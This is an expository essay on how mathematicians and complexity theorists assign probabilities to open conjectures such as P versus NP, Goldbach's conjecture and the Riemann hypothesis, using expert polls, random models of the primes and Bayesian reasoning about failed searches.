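You should switch to P = NP if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p). Suppose you think news of a solution is 20 times as likely if P = NP, because someone only has to stumble on an algorithm. If p was 0.9, the odds become 0.9 to 0.1 × 20, or 0.9 to 2, and your credence in P ≠ NP falls to 31%. If p was 0.99, the odds become 0.99 to 0.2, and your credence falls only to 83%. Your answer after hearing the news depends on both how sure you were of P ≠ NP and how hard you think a proof would be, so two people who agree on only one of these can give different answers.

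A person who keeps P ≠ NP has told you only that their p/(1 − p) is greater than their b/a. They could be almost certain that P ≠ NP, or think a proof isn't so much harder to find than an algorithm.

Several respondents pointed out that the answer also depends on who the visitors are, so the 80% partly reflects the choice of Razborov, Wigderson and Yao, who all work on complexity and believe P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow reasoned that such people would have proved P ≠ NP, but that he might answer differently if the visitors were Karp, Robert Tarjan and Noga Alon, who are known for algorithms. András Salamon would have chosen P = NP if they had been Vardi, Knuth, Lipton and Viola. Gasarch considered using a mixed group next time, until a proofreader objected that the question would then measure which sages people respected most.

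### Ryan Williams's numbers

Researchers rarely give probabilities for individual open problems. The best-known set is in "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity", an article by Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces the full list. Several entries mention circuits, fixed networks of logic gates with a separate network for each input length.

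| Statement | Rough meaning | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EXP^NP ≠ BPP | Exponential time with free answers to NP questions is more powerful than fast randomized computation | 99% |
| NEXP ⊄ P/poly | Some problem whose yes answers a computer can check in exponential time has no polynomial-sized circuits | 97% |
| L ≠ NP | Some NP problem needs more than a tiny (logarithmic) amount of memory | 95% |
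| NP ⊄ SIZE(n^k) | For each fixed k, some NP problem needs circuits larger than about n^k | 93% |
| BPP ⊆ SUBEXP | Fast randomized algorithms have replacements without randomness that take less than exponential time | 90% |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Some problem that needs only polynomial memory has no polynomial-time algorithm | 90% |
| P ≠ NP | The question in Gasarch's polls | 80% |
| ETH | Every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time | 70% |
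| NC¹ ≠ TC⁰ | Polynomial-sized logical formulas can do something that constant-depth neural networks of polynomial size can't | 50% |
| NEXP ≠ EXP | The exponential-time version of P ≠ NP | 45% |
| SETH | For satisfiability with long conditions, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities | 25% |
| NEXP ≠ coNEXP | At exponential scale, some no answers lack the kind of proof that every yes answer has | 20% |
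| NSETH | Even a proof that such a formula has no solution can't be much shorter than 2ⁿ | 15% |
| L ≠ RL | Coin flips let a computer with tiny memory solve more problems | 5% |

These numbers are consistent with the known implications. ETH implies P ≠ NP, which implies P ≠ PSPACE, and Williams gives them 70%, 80% and 90%. SETH implies ETH, and NSETH implies SETH. The numbers also imply some opinions that Williams doesn't state. Since P = PSPACE would imply P = NP, half of his 20% for P = NP must be for the much more drastic possibility that P = PSPACE. If P ≠ NP, his probability that 3SAT takes exponential time is 70/80, or about 88%.

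The individual figures are rough. In a passage that Computer Science Stack Exchange (2019) quotes, Williams warned that they are "nothing too rigorous" and that the comparison between problems matters more. In an interview with Peterman, *MIT Complexity Theorist*, he recalled that he first put P ≠ NP at about 75%, then raised it to 80% after his college classmate Scott Aaronson objected. That is a sizable change in the odds, from 3 to 1 to 4 to 1.

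He stops at 80% because algorithms keep surprising him. He told Peterman that proving a problem hard usually confirms what everyone expected, but new algorithms often do things his intuition had ruled out. After enough of these surprises, he began to doubt how well he understood computation.

Some of the stranger entries also have definite reasons behind them. Williams gives an 80% chance that NEXP = coNEXP, and his argument is roughly as follows. Suppose there are a million puzzles of a certain length, like the dinner party puzzle, and a reliable friend tells you that exactly 600,000 of them have solutions. You can then prove that a particular puzzle has no solution by solving 600,000 others. This is impractical for everyday use, but a computer with exponential time can go through every puzzle of a given length, so it only needs to be given the count. Williams thinks it possible that a computation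 of the same kind could find the count by itself, in which case "no" answers would have proofs just as "yes" answers do.

The low number for SETH is harder to interpret. Williams has tried to refute SETH since graduate school, and his attempts have all failed but led him to solve other problems. He says that believing SETH is false gives him good ideas and that it hardly matters to him whether it actually is. Seto also works on refuting SETH and admits having no real grounds for thinking it false. A researcher may adopt a belief partly because it is useful, and a number based on such a belief is not purely an estimate of how likely the statement is to be true.

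Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that Williams's 20% for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high." He found the 80% for NEXP = coNEXP even more surprising, although he agreed that NC¹ and TC⁰ might be equal, given how powerful neural networks have become. In the 2019 poll, he compared people who believe P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive. Fortnow and Williams would both answer P ≠ NP on Gasarch's form, despite their different levels of confidence.

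### Knuth, Lipton and what they doubt

Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, takes P = NP seriously but doesn't expect a fast algorithm from it. In the 2002 poll, he predicted that somebody would prove P = NP in the worst possible way, by showing that an algorithm exists without giving any idea how long it takes. He described a precedent in the 2019 poll. For certain families of networks, mathematicians have proved that a polynomial-time test for membership exists. The test looks for a finite list of forbidden patterns, but for all but a few families, nobody knows what is on the list.

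Richard Lipton, who writes a blog with Ken Regan about P versus NP, has changed his answer over the years. In *Polls and Predictions and P=NP* (Lipton, 2011), he voted for P = NP and Regan voted against. According to a comment under Fortnow's 2018 post, Lipton changed his mind when he realized that a proof of P = NP would also have to prove that some other problems are hard for circuits, and that none of the proposed strategies seemed to take this into account. By the time of Lipton's *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020), Regan was describing Lipton's opinion as "fluid."

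A draft for their blog, *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, gives Lipton's reasons for staying open-minded. Mathematicians have guessed wrong about famous questions before, and the theorems that point toward P ≠ NP are very weak. He also uses numbers to show how much the formal question differs from the practical one. If P = NP, the fastest algorithm for satisfiability might still take n^(2^1000) steps, which is polynomial but useless in practice. If P ≠ NP, satisfiability might need only n^(log n) steps. For 300 guests that is about 2 × 10^20 steps, a large computation but far smaller than checking all 2 × 10^90 possible guest lists.

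So Knuth and Lipton aren't predicting that somebody will find a practical way to solve all NP problems. Yuri Gurevich, who voted for P = NP in 2002, also said that P = NP wouldn't make the standard problems feasible in practice. Complexity theorists probably agree more about whether NP problems can all be solved in practice than about whether P = NP, but the polls cover only the second question.

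Claimed solutions to P versus NP lean the other way. In Gerhard Woeginger's list of them, Regan counted 62 claims that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP. Regan suggests that it is easier to imagine you have proved an existence claim, such as P = NP. The list records mistakes or unaccepted claims, so it isn't evidence about P versus NP, but it does show that how often people announce an answer depends heavily on the form of the claim.

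### When a proof will come

Gasarch's respondents agree much less about when somebody will settle the question. The share who expected an answer before 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. But 21 people gave no date in 2002. Leaving them out raises that year's share to 62 out of 79, or 78%, which means the share fell sharply by 2012 and only partly recovered by 2019. In 2019, 55% of the experts expected an answer before 2100, compared with 69% of the other respondents.

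Some of these forecasts have already failed. In 2002, seventeen people expected an answer before 2020. The complexity theorist Juris Hartmanis predicted 2012, and in the second poll Lipton predicted December 12 of that year. Fortnow said in 2019 that his answer would always be 50 years in the future. He was treating a solution as an event with the same small chance every year, so decades without one don't bring it closer.

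In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson compared his confidence in P ≠ NP to his confidence that a giant marmoset from Venus wouldn't eat him the next day. But he had until recently refused to guess when the problem would be solved, because he agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can give decent probabilities for events that depend on new knowledge.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote in a November 25 blog post of feeling "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far. Fortnow drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In his post on the result, he wrote that algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, could be much weaker than ordinary computers, and that the new proof gives no technique for handling the full power of computation. He compared setting language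 models to work on P versus NP to getting many cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the Moon.

In June 2026, Fortnow complained on the blog Computational Complexity that he couldn't get an AI to give him a full machine-checked proof even of the trivial fact that a problem in P stays in P when its yes and no answers are swapped. He recommended starting with BPP ⊆ SUBEXP, which Williams considers 90% likely to be true, or with a proof that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm. Both should be vastly simpler than P ≠ NP, but he expected those attempts to fail too.

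Aaronson and Fortnow are both about as sure as anyone that P ≠ NP, so their disagreement is almost entirely about *a*, the chance that someone finds a proof if P ≠ NP is true. Gasarch's decision to switch at 3 a.m. depended on *a* being tiny. In November 2026 OpenAI proved a lower limit on the arithmetic needed to multiply two matrices, and the limit matched the fastest known method. Gasarch had wondered whether someone would find a faster method, but he admitted afterwards that he had never considered that someone might prove there wasn't one.

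## Numerical checks and random models

Number theorists can test many of their conjectures one number at a time, which complexity theorists can't do with P ≠ NP. Number theorists can also treat the primes as if they were random and calculate how likely a counterexample would be. Both methods have worked well on some famous conjectures and misled people on others.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742. *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem* (Bhowmik and Grimmelt, 2026) still describes it as unanswered. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and several collaborators ran the largest check described here. Their project page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, reports that the check reached 4 × 10^18 in April 2012 without finding an exception. It took the equivalent of about 780 years on one processor core.

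For each even number, their program looked for the smallest prime that leaves a prime when subtracted from it. For 100 this is 3, because 97 is prime. The largest they found was 9,781, for the number 3,325,581,707,333,960,528, where about 1,200 smaller primes fail. For a number of that size to be a counterexample, every prime up to half its value would have to fail, and there are more than 10^16 of those.

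### The chance of an exception

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about one in 14 near a million and one in 43 near 4 × 10^18, the checked limit for even numbers.

1. There are about N/2, or 2 × 10^18, ways to split N into two parts if the order doesn't matter.
2. In most splits, each part has a chance of roughly 1/43 of being prime. If these chances are independent, both parts are prime with a chance of 1/(ln N)², or about 1 in 1,835.
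3. The expected number of prime pairs is therefore 2 × 10^18 / 1,835, or about 1.1 × 10^15. (Counting 3 + 97 and 97 + 3 separately gives the usual formula, N/(ln N)².)
4. If the splits are also independent of each other, the chance that none of them works is (1 − 1/1,835)^(2 × 10^18), or about e^(−1.1 × 10^15).

Larger even numbers have more splits, so they are even less likely to fail. Adding up the chances for all of them gives the expected number of exceptions beyond the limit, which is only about 2,000 times the chance for the first number alone. As a decimal, this expected number has more than 400 trillion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. In *Goldbach Conjecture*, Farhadian (2025) gets a similar figure, e^(−10^15), from a slightly different count.

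The same four steps give the same tiny chance of failure for an odd N, but about 95% of odd numbers near 4 × 10^18 are not the sum of two primes. Two odd numbers have an even sum, so an odd N is a sum of two primes only if one of them is 2 and N − 2 is also prime.

The mistake is assuming independence in step 2. Bhowmik and Grimmelt explain how to correct it. All primes except 2 are odd, so an odd number near N has a 2/ln N chance of being prime and an even number has none. If N is even, its two parts are either both odd or both even, which doubles the expected number of pairs. If N is odd, one part is always even, and the expected number drops to about zero. Divisibility by 3 has a similar effect, multiplying the expected number by 3/2 if N is a multiple of 3 and by 3/4 if it isn't. Multiples of 6 should therefore have about twice as many pairs as other even numbers of similar size. Small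 numbers already show signs of this, since 96 has seven prime pairs and 98 has three.

G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood made this correction for every prime about a century ago. For even N, the combined factor never falls below 1.32, so the corrected model makes exceptions even less likely. The model also fits the data. According to the project page, a refined version of the formula is off by at most 40,150 pairs for any even number up to 10^10. Each even number near the top of that range has more than 25 million pairs, counting both orders.

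This doesn't justify a credence of 1 − e^(−10^15) in Goldbach's conjecture. That figure accounts only for the chance of an exception if the random model is right, and the primes might have some structure that nobody has noticed. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that such a structure exists and produces an exception, your credence in an exception should be about one in a million, even though the model's probability of one has about 400 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

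By Farhadian's figures, the expected number of exceptions above 40,000 is only about 10^−86. If you fully trusted the model, you could have stopped checking there. Continuing to 4 × 10^18 was useful mainly as a test of the model, because it gave many more chances to detect any unnoticed structure.

Mathematicians have proved much less than this evidence suggests. János Pintz's 2018 bound allows up to about X^0.72 exceptions among the numbers below X, for large X. Mathematicians have got further with the easier claim that every odd number above 5 is the sum of *three* primes, where a number N can be split in about N² ways instead of about N. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof passed a formal check in November 2026.

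### Mertens and the coin tosses

Franz Mertens based an 1897 conjecture on a table he had computed by hand. The conjecture concerns the Möbius function, which assigns 1, −1 or 0 to each whole number. The value is 0 if some prime divides the number more than once. Otherwise it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. The first ten values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1. The running total up to x is called M(x), so M(10) = −1. Mertens conjectured that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for all x above 1.

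Mertens's table went up to 10,000. As *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) recounts, von Sterneck extended the tables to selected values up to 5 million and proposed half of √x as the limit for x above 200. In 1963 Neubauer found that this stricter limit fails near 7.76 × 10^9. Mertens's own limit passed every check, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it fails too. Their proof didn't identify a number where it fails, and no one has found one since. In *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, Hurst (2016) computed every total up to 10^16. From x = 33 on, they all stay within 0.571√x of zero, a bound that *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) quotes from Hurst.

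Suppose you tossed a coin to decide the sign of each nonzero value. About 61% of whole numbers have a nonzero value, so the total would typically be about √(0.61x), or 0.78√x, in size. At any given large x it would have about a 20% chance of exceeding Mertens's limits, and sooner or later it would exceed any fixed multiple of √x. In 1968 I. J. Good and Robert Churchhouse used this comparison to predict a growth rate for M(x) that implied Mertens was wrong.

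The coin-toss model correctly predicts that Mertens's conjecture is false, but it is inaccurate over the range people can check. Coin tosses would almost certainly have crossed Mertens's limits many times before 10^16, while the real sum stays within them. Unlike coin tosses, the real signs aren't independent. For example, the value for 15 is the product of the values for 3 and 5.

Odlyzko and te Riele used a more accurate description, in which M(x)/√x is roughly a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function. The waves mostly cancel, but occasionally many line up. They proved that the ratio eventually goes above 1.06 and below −1.009, and Hurst extended these bounds to about 1.83 and −1.83. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) shows that the conjecture first fails before x reaches roughly e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 quintillion digits, compared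 with 17 for 10^16.

Thomas Stieltjes claimed in 1885 to have proved a weaker statement, that M(x) stays below *some* fixed multiple of √x, but he never published a proof. No computation contradicts the statement, yet most experts think it is false, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021).

### Littlewood's crossing

If a number near t is prime with chance 1/ln t, adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. The result is the logarithmic integral, li(x). There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(x) is about 130 too high. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the estimate was always too high. Up to 10^19, it is never below the true count, according to a fact check by the website plusbeauxjours, *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*.

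Littlewood nevertheless proved in 1914 that the true count overtakes li(x) and that the lead changes infinitely often. Ivić, in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, cites te Riele's result that the first crossing occurs below 6.69 × 10^370. Later work found a crossing near 1.4 × 10^316.

The estimate is too high by about √x/ln x on average, and the true count fluctuates around that average. Littlewood proved that the fluctuations sometimes reach a constant multiple of √x/ln x times ln ln ln x. The triple logarithm grows without bound, so the fluctuations eventually exceed the average error. But it grows very slowly, from 1.33 at x = 10^19 to only 1.89 at x = 10^316, and even the largest numbers anyone has checked are too small to show much of that growth.

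If the primes were a random set, their count would often be above li(x) and often below it, and people would have seen a crossing almost at once. Here too, the random model correctly predicted a crossing but put it too early.

### Maier's theorem

In 1985, the year of the Mertens disproof, Helmut Maier proved that the simplest random model of the primes, which Harald Cramér proposed in 1936, also gives wrong answers about the long run. In this model, you put each number n into a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, and guess that whatever is almost certain for the random set is true of the primes.

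The stretch of numbers that starts at x and has length (ln x)³ should contain about (ln x)² primes. In Cramér's random set, the actual count divided by this estimate approaches 1 as x grows. Maier proved that this ratio does not approach 1 for the real primes. However large x gets, some stretches contain more primes than estimated and others contain fewer, in both cases by at least a fixed percentage.

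Small primes cause this. Of the six numbers that follow a multiple of 30, only the first can be prime, because each of the others is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. But eight of every 30 consecutive numbers are not divisible by any of these primes, so six consecutive numbers contain 1.6 possible primes on average. Maier replaced 30 with the product of many more small primes and showed that the imbalance next to its multiples persists over much longer stretches than the random model allows.

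This problem affects Goldbach's conjecture less, because the expected number of prime pairs comes from all the numbers up to N. A shortage of primes in one short stretch hardly changes the total.

### Where a counterexample would be

Checking small cases is most informative when any counterexample would probably be small. A random model can help us judge whether that is so. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses two similar-looking equations for which the answers are very different.

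Fermat's last theorem implies that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If a and b are around D, there are about D² possible sums. These sums are around D⁴, where only about one number in D³ is a fourth power. The expected number of solutions of this size is roughly 1/D, so nearly all the chance of a solution comes from the smallest numbers. Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. After checking a modest number of cases, they are 99.99% sure there is none for any exponent above 3.

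In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive integers. If a, b and c range up to D, there are about D³ sums, and a random model gives each a chance of roughly 1/D³ of being a fourth power. The model therefore predicts about the same number of new solutions each time D doubles. Solutions should be rare but never run out, so a search that finds none among small numbers isn't strong evidence for the conjecture. Noam Elkies disproved it in 1988. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

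| Conjecture | Where the random model puts counterexamples | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldbach | Among the smallest numbers, if anywhere | Open as of July 2026 |
| No solution to a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ | Among the smallest numbers, if anywhere | True |
| No solution to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ | Thinly spread over all sizes | False |
| Mertens | Certain to appear eventually | False |
| Prime count always below li(x) | Certain to appear eventually | False |

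In the last three cases, the early checks favored the conjecture, but the random model correctly pointed against it. These examples are famous because the checks failed, so they don't show how often checks fail. They do show that many successful checks can provide almost no evidence, and that we can often tell this in advance. A random model needs a different kind of scrutiny. For Goldbach, the important question is whether anything besides small factors connects the primes in a pair.

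### The Riemann hypothesis before its proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, which have two coordinates. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the inputs that make the function zero all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's center line. These zeros determine how unevenly the primes are spread, and one off the line would make the spread more uneven. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann wrote only that the hypothesis was "very likely."

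By 2022 mathematicians had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, up to a height of 3 × 10^12 in the strip, and all of them were on the line. Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how these checks can be rigorous. A computer counts how many times a certain real-valued function changes sign along the line, and each change guarantees a zero there. It then computes the total number of zeros in the strip up to the same height. If the two numbers match, no zero up to that height is off the line.

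Alan Turing invented this method, but he hoped his own calculation in 1950 would find a zero off the line. Littlewood's proof of the crossing had shown how misleading a long table can be. In 1962 he wrote that he believed the hypothesis was false and could imagine no reason why it should be true.

Ivić collected arguments for doubting the hypothesis. One is that the graph of the real-valued function sometimes barely crosses zero. If it ever turned back just short of zero at a great height, the hypothesis would be false, and Odlyzko had found 1,976 places in a single block of zeros where it came very close to doing so. Another argument concerns a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed. It has a symmetry much like that of the zeta function and infinitely many zeros on the center line, but also infinitely many off it, including one at a height of only about 85.7. So the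 symmetry isn't enough to keep the zeros on the line. Ivić concedes that the zeta function is a product with one factor for each prime, while the Davenport–Heilbronn function isn't, and that this difference is probably crucial.

Even 12 trillion zeros may not be many. Odlyzko warned that the zeta function would probably not show its true behavior until the number of zeros up to a given height routinely differed by more than 100 from the smooth formula that approximates it. The largest difference Farmer reports is 3.345. By a theorem of Atle Selberg, typical differences reach 100 only at heights so large that their digit count itself has more than 80,000 digits.

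Farmer accepts this warning but uses it against the doubters. They generally argue that something would be surprising if the hypothesis were true, and Farmer replies that it wouldn't be. For example, the largest values of the zeta function computed so far are next to unusually wide gaps between zeros, so some people expected counterexamples there. Farmer studies large random matrices, which have many of the same statistics as the zeta function, to see what happens at heights no computer can reach. There the largest values have a different cause, so the pattern in the computed data is misleading. Farmer doesn't claim that this makes the hypothesis true, and even suggests that somebody write a companion paper on why there are no good reasons to believe it.

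The coin-toss model did give a reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that, for any exponent above 1/2, M(x) grows no faster than x raised to that exponent. A running total of coin tosses almost certainly meets this condition, although it breaks Mertens's stricter one. The model therefore predicted that Mertens's conjecture was false and Riemann's was true. Both predictions had been confirmed by November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that proof as correct.

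### The presumption of independence

Most of the random models above rely on the same rule. If you know nothing about how A and B are related, you estimate the chance of both by multiplying your estimates for each. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, call this the presumption of independence. They reviewed a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated, from a random sample, that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because nobody has a precise test for which of these arguments are valid.

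Estimates that use the rule can be wrong by chance, or because A and B are related. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a³ + b³ = c³. The rule predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, and it gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this argument centuries before they proved Fermat's last theorem in general.

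Christiano and colleagues want a computer program that reasons like this, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and any set of arguments about it and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof. The estimator's guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the parts, and its guesses should be consistent with anything the arguments prove. They shouldn't change when arguments are irrelevant, repeated or reordered. The estimator should also presume independence until an argument provides a reason not to. In 2022 they knew of no program that met all these requirements.

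The simplest candidate method treats every step of a computation as independent of the others. For a small circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, it estimates that the output is 1 about 47% of the time. The true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the steps share an input, so they are not independent.

Even an ideal estimator's guess would sometimes get worse after a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, you can't tell which, and you want their sum. Your best guess is 0. If someone proves that A is 1, your best guess becomes 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and your guess has moved further from the truth. Someone could usually mislead you by choosing which valid arguments to show you.

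Unlike heuristic estimators of this kind, the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues wouldn't raise the probability they assign to the twin prime conjecture just because someone presented a good heuristic argument for it.

Later work has mostly refined the requirements. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies them for circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If you expect one more argument to raise your estimate from 10% to 20% on average, your estimate should already be 20%. The paper also discusses a "no-coincidence" principle that every mathematical fact has an adequate heuristic explanation.

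Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in neural networks, and they expect many important claims about these networks to be impossible to prove formally. A heuristic estimator might still give a probability that a network will behave badly on some rare input. Like the estimate for a³ + b³ = c³, that probability could change completely if someone noticed a connection between parts of the network that the estimator had treated as independent.

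## Failed searches and connected results

Complexity theorists have no numerical checks or random model to support P ≠ NP. They believe it partly because nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, such as 3SAT, and partly because the conjecture fits well with other results. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

### How much a failed search tells you

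Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a certain algorithm exists, and a 90% chance that researchers would have found it by now if it did. Out of 100 such problems, the algorithm would exist for 50, and researchers would have found it for 45. Of the 55 problems with no known algorithm, five would have one that researchers missed. After the failed search, your credence that the algorithm exists should therefore be 5/55, or about 9%.

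In general, let p be your credence that a solution exists before anyone searches, and let q be the chance that the search so far would have found it if it exists. After the search fails, your credence should be

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5, the results are:

| q | Credence that a solution exists after the search fails |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
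| 0.99 | 1% |

Two people who start from the same p can end up far apart if they disagree about q. Ryan Williams gives P = NP a 20% chance, while Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, argues for something like 1%. If both had started at 50% and used only this formula, Williams would think the search had a 75% chance of finding an algorithm and Aaronson would think it had a 99% chance. (Neither of them says he got his number this way.)

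Nobody can measure q directly, because that would take a list of all the problems that have solutions, and a problem whose solution hasn't been found looks just like one with no solution. OpenAI has reported a slightly similar figure. According to Gasarch, its model attempted roughly 4,000 open problems and got full or partial results on 372 families of them. If that means q is around 0.1 for a single attempt, one failure should hardly change your mind about whether a solution exists. Gasarch thinks that even ten years of failure by AI probably wouldn't show that known techniques can't solve a problem, because AI may not make all the connections between areas of mathematics in that time, and the companies may stop trying.

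### A thousand searches or two

People usually argue that q is high by pointing to the number of attempts. If a thousand researchers each independently have a 1% chance of finding an algorithm, then q = 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%.

The case for P ≠ NP looks very strong on this count. Theorists have shown that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including problems about airline schedules, protein folding and Super Mario Bros. In *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, the physicist Aram Harrow points out that before anyone understood NP-completeness, thousands of people in unrelated fields were unknowingly looking for a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

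Harrow also gives the counterargument that these researchers kept finding algorithms that used the same few kinds of structure. Some problems have no misleading local optima, so small improvements eventually lead to the best answer. Others split like the branches of a tree into parts that can be solved separately and combined. Perhaps there are few other kinds of fast algorithm to find, or perhaps everyone learned similar mathematics. If the thousand searches tested only two ideas, each with a 30% chance of working, then q is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and a credence of 50% falls only to 33%.

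More searching of the same kind also provides only limited evidence. Suppose you think that if a fast algorithm exists, there is a 10% chance it is of a kind that none of these researchers would ever consider. Then q can't go above 0.9, and someone who started out 50% confident that a fast algorithm exists should never go below 9%, however many people try to find one.

Richard Lipton gives two more reasons to think q is low. Most people who looked for algorithms wanted practical ones, and an algorithm that takes n^20 steps is about as useless to them as one that takes 2^n. And since nearly everyone "knows" that P ≠ NP, few researchers now try to prove that P = NP and funders don't support it, so the belief itself makes the search weaker. An algorithm from October 2026 illustrates the first reason. It refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but nobody looking for faster software would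 have found it, because it just tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

Lipton's point is weaker as a defense of the possibility that a *useful* algorithm exists. *Reasons to believe*, a 2006 blog post by Aaronson with ten arguments for P ≠ NP, notes that people had methods for linear programming and for recognizing primes that were fast in practice long before anyone proved that fast algorithms exist. Industry has wanted similarly practical methods for NP-complete problems for half a century. In 2006, satisfiability software worked surprisingly well on some kinds of formula but failed on others, such as those that encode factoring.

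### The Cook–Levin theorem and 3SUM

Gasarch finds the failed attempts less convincing than the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would put every NP problem in P. He made this comparison in a draft that he published about two years later, in November 2026, as part of *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*. In the draft, he applies the same test to some other hardness assumptions (unproven claims that no algorithm beats a stated speed).

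One of these is about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list of n integers add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and most theorists believed that no algorithm could do it in n^1.99, or n to any other fixed power below 2. Many people had tried to find one and failed. Gasarch had cited the Cook–Levin theorem in support of P ≠ NP, but for 3SUM he could write only "Darn!", because it has no such theorem. Theorists knew of 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, compared with tens of thousands of NP-complete ones. He made the same complaint about ETH and the corresponding assumption for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. He still believed all three conjectures, and AI systems refuted them in October 2026.

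The theorem matters because it pools the searches, which raises q, and because it makes the consequences of P = NP so sweeping that you might reasonably start with a lower p. It isn't direct evidence that satisfiability is hard, since it would hold even if P = NP. 3SUM had no such theorem, so the search behind it was smaller, and a slightly faster algorithm wouldn't have overturned much else. Gasarch identified this weakness before the refutations. But ETH is about 3SAT itself, which a great many people had worked on, so even extensive study of a problem doesn't make every claim about its difficulty safe.

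### The failure to find a proof

People have also failed to prove P ≠ NP, and by the same reasoning that should count in favor of P = NP. Let r be the chance that somebody would have found a proof by now if P ≠ NP. The credence in P = NP after both failures is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Let q be the chance that mathematicians would have found a proof by now if a conjecture were true, and r the chance that they would have found a disproof if it were false. If q and r are both 0.9, the failures to find a proof and a disproof cancel out, and a credence of 50% stays at 50%. If q is 0.9 and r is only 0.05, the credence falls to 9.5%, almost as low as if nobody had looked for a disproof.

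Aaronson answers the objection by arguing that r is tiny. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every fast algorithm and also show why 3SAT is hard when 2SAT, the version with at most two entries per condition, is easy.

A commenter on Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) objects that Alan Turing's short proof about the halting problem also had to exclude infinitely many algorithms. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Another commenter replies that his proof excludes all algorithms regardless of speed, which is easier than excluding only the fast ones. The objection is still a good one, since the number of algorithms can't be the whole difficulty. A better explanation of the difficulty is that theorists have proved that Turing's method won't work for P versus NP.

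### Barrier results

A barrier result is a proof that a family of methods can't settle a question. The oldest one for P versus NP, from the 1970s, rules out proofs that still work if you give every computer the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed type of question in one step. Theorists say that such proofs relativize. Turing's argument relativizes because it involves running programs and producing a different result from each one, which works whether or not the programs use an oracle.

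Suppose the oracle answers any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer with this oracle can solve all those problems quickly. Giving it evidence to check doesn't let it solve any others quickly, because a computer with polynomial memory could try all possible pieces of evidence one after another, reusing the same memory, so P = NP with this oracle.

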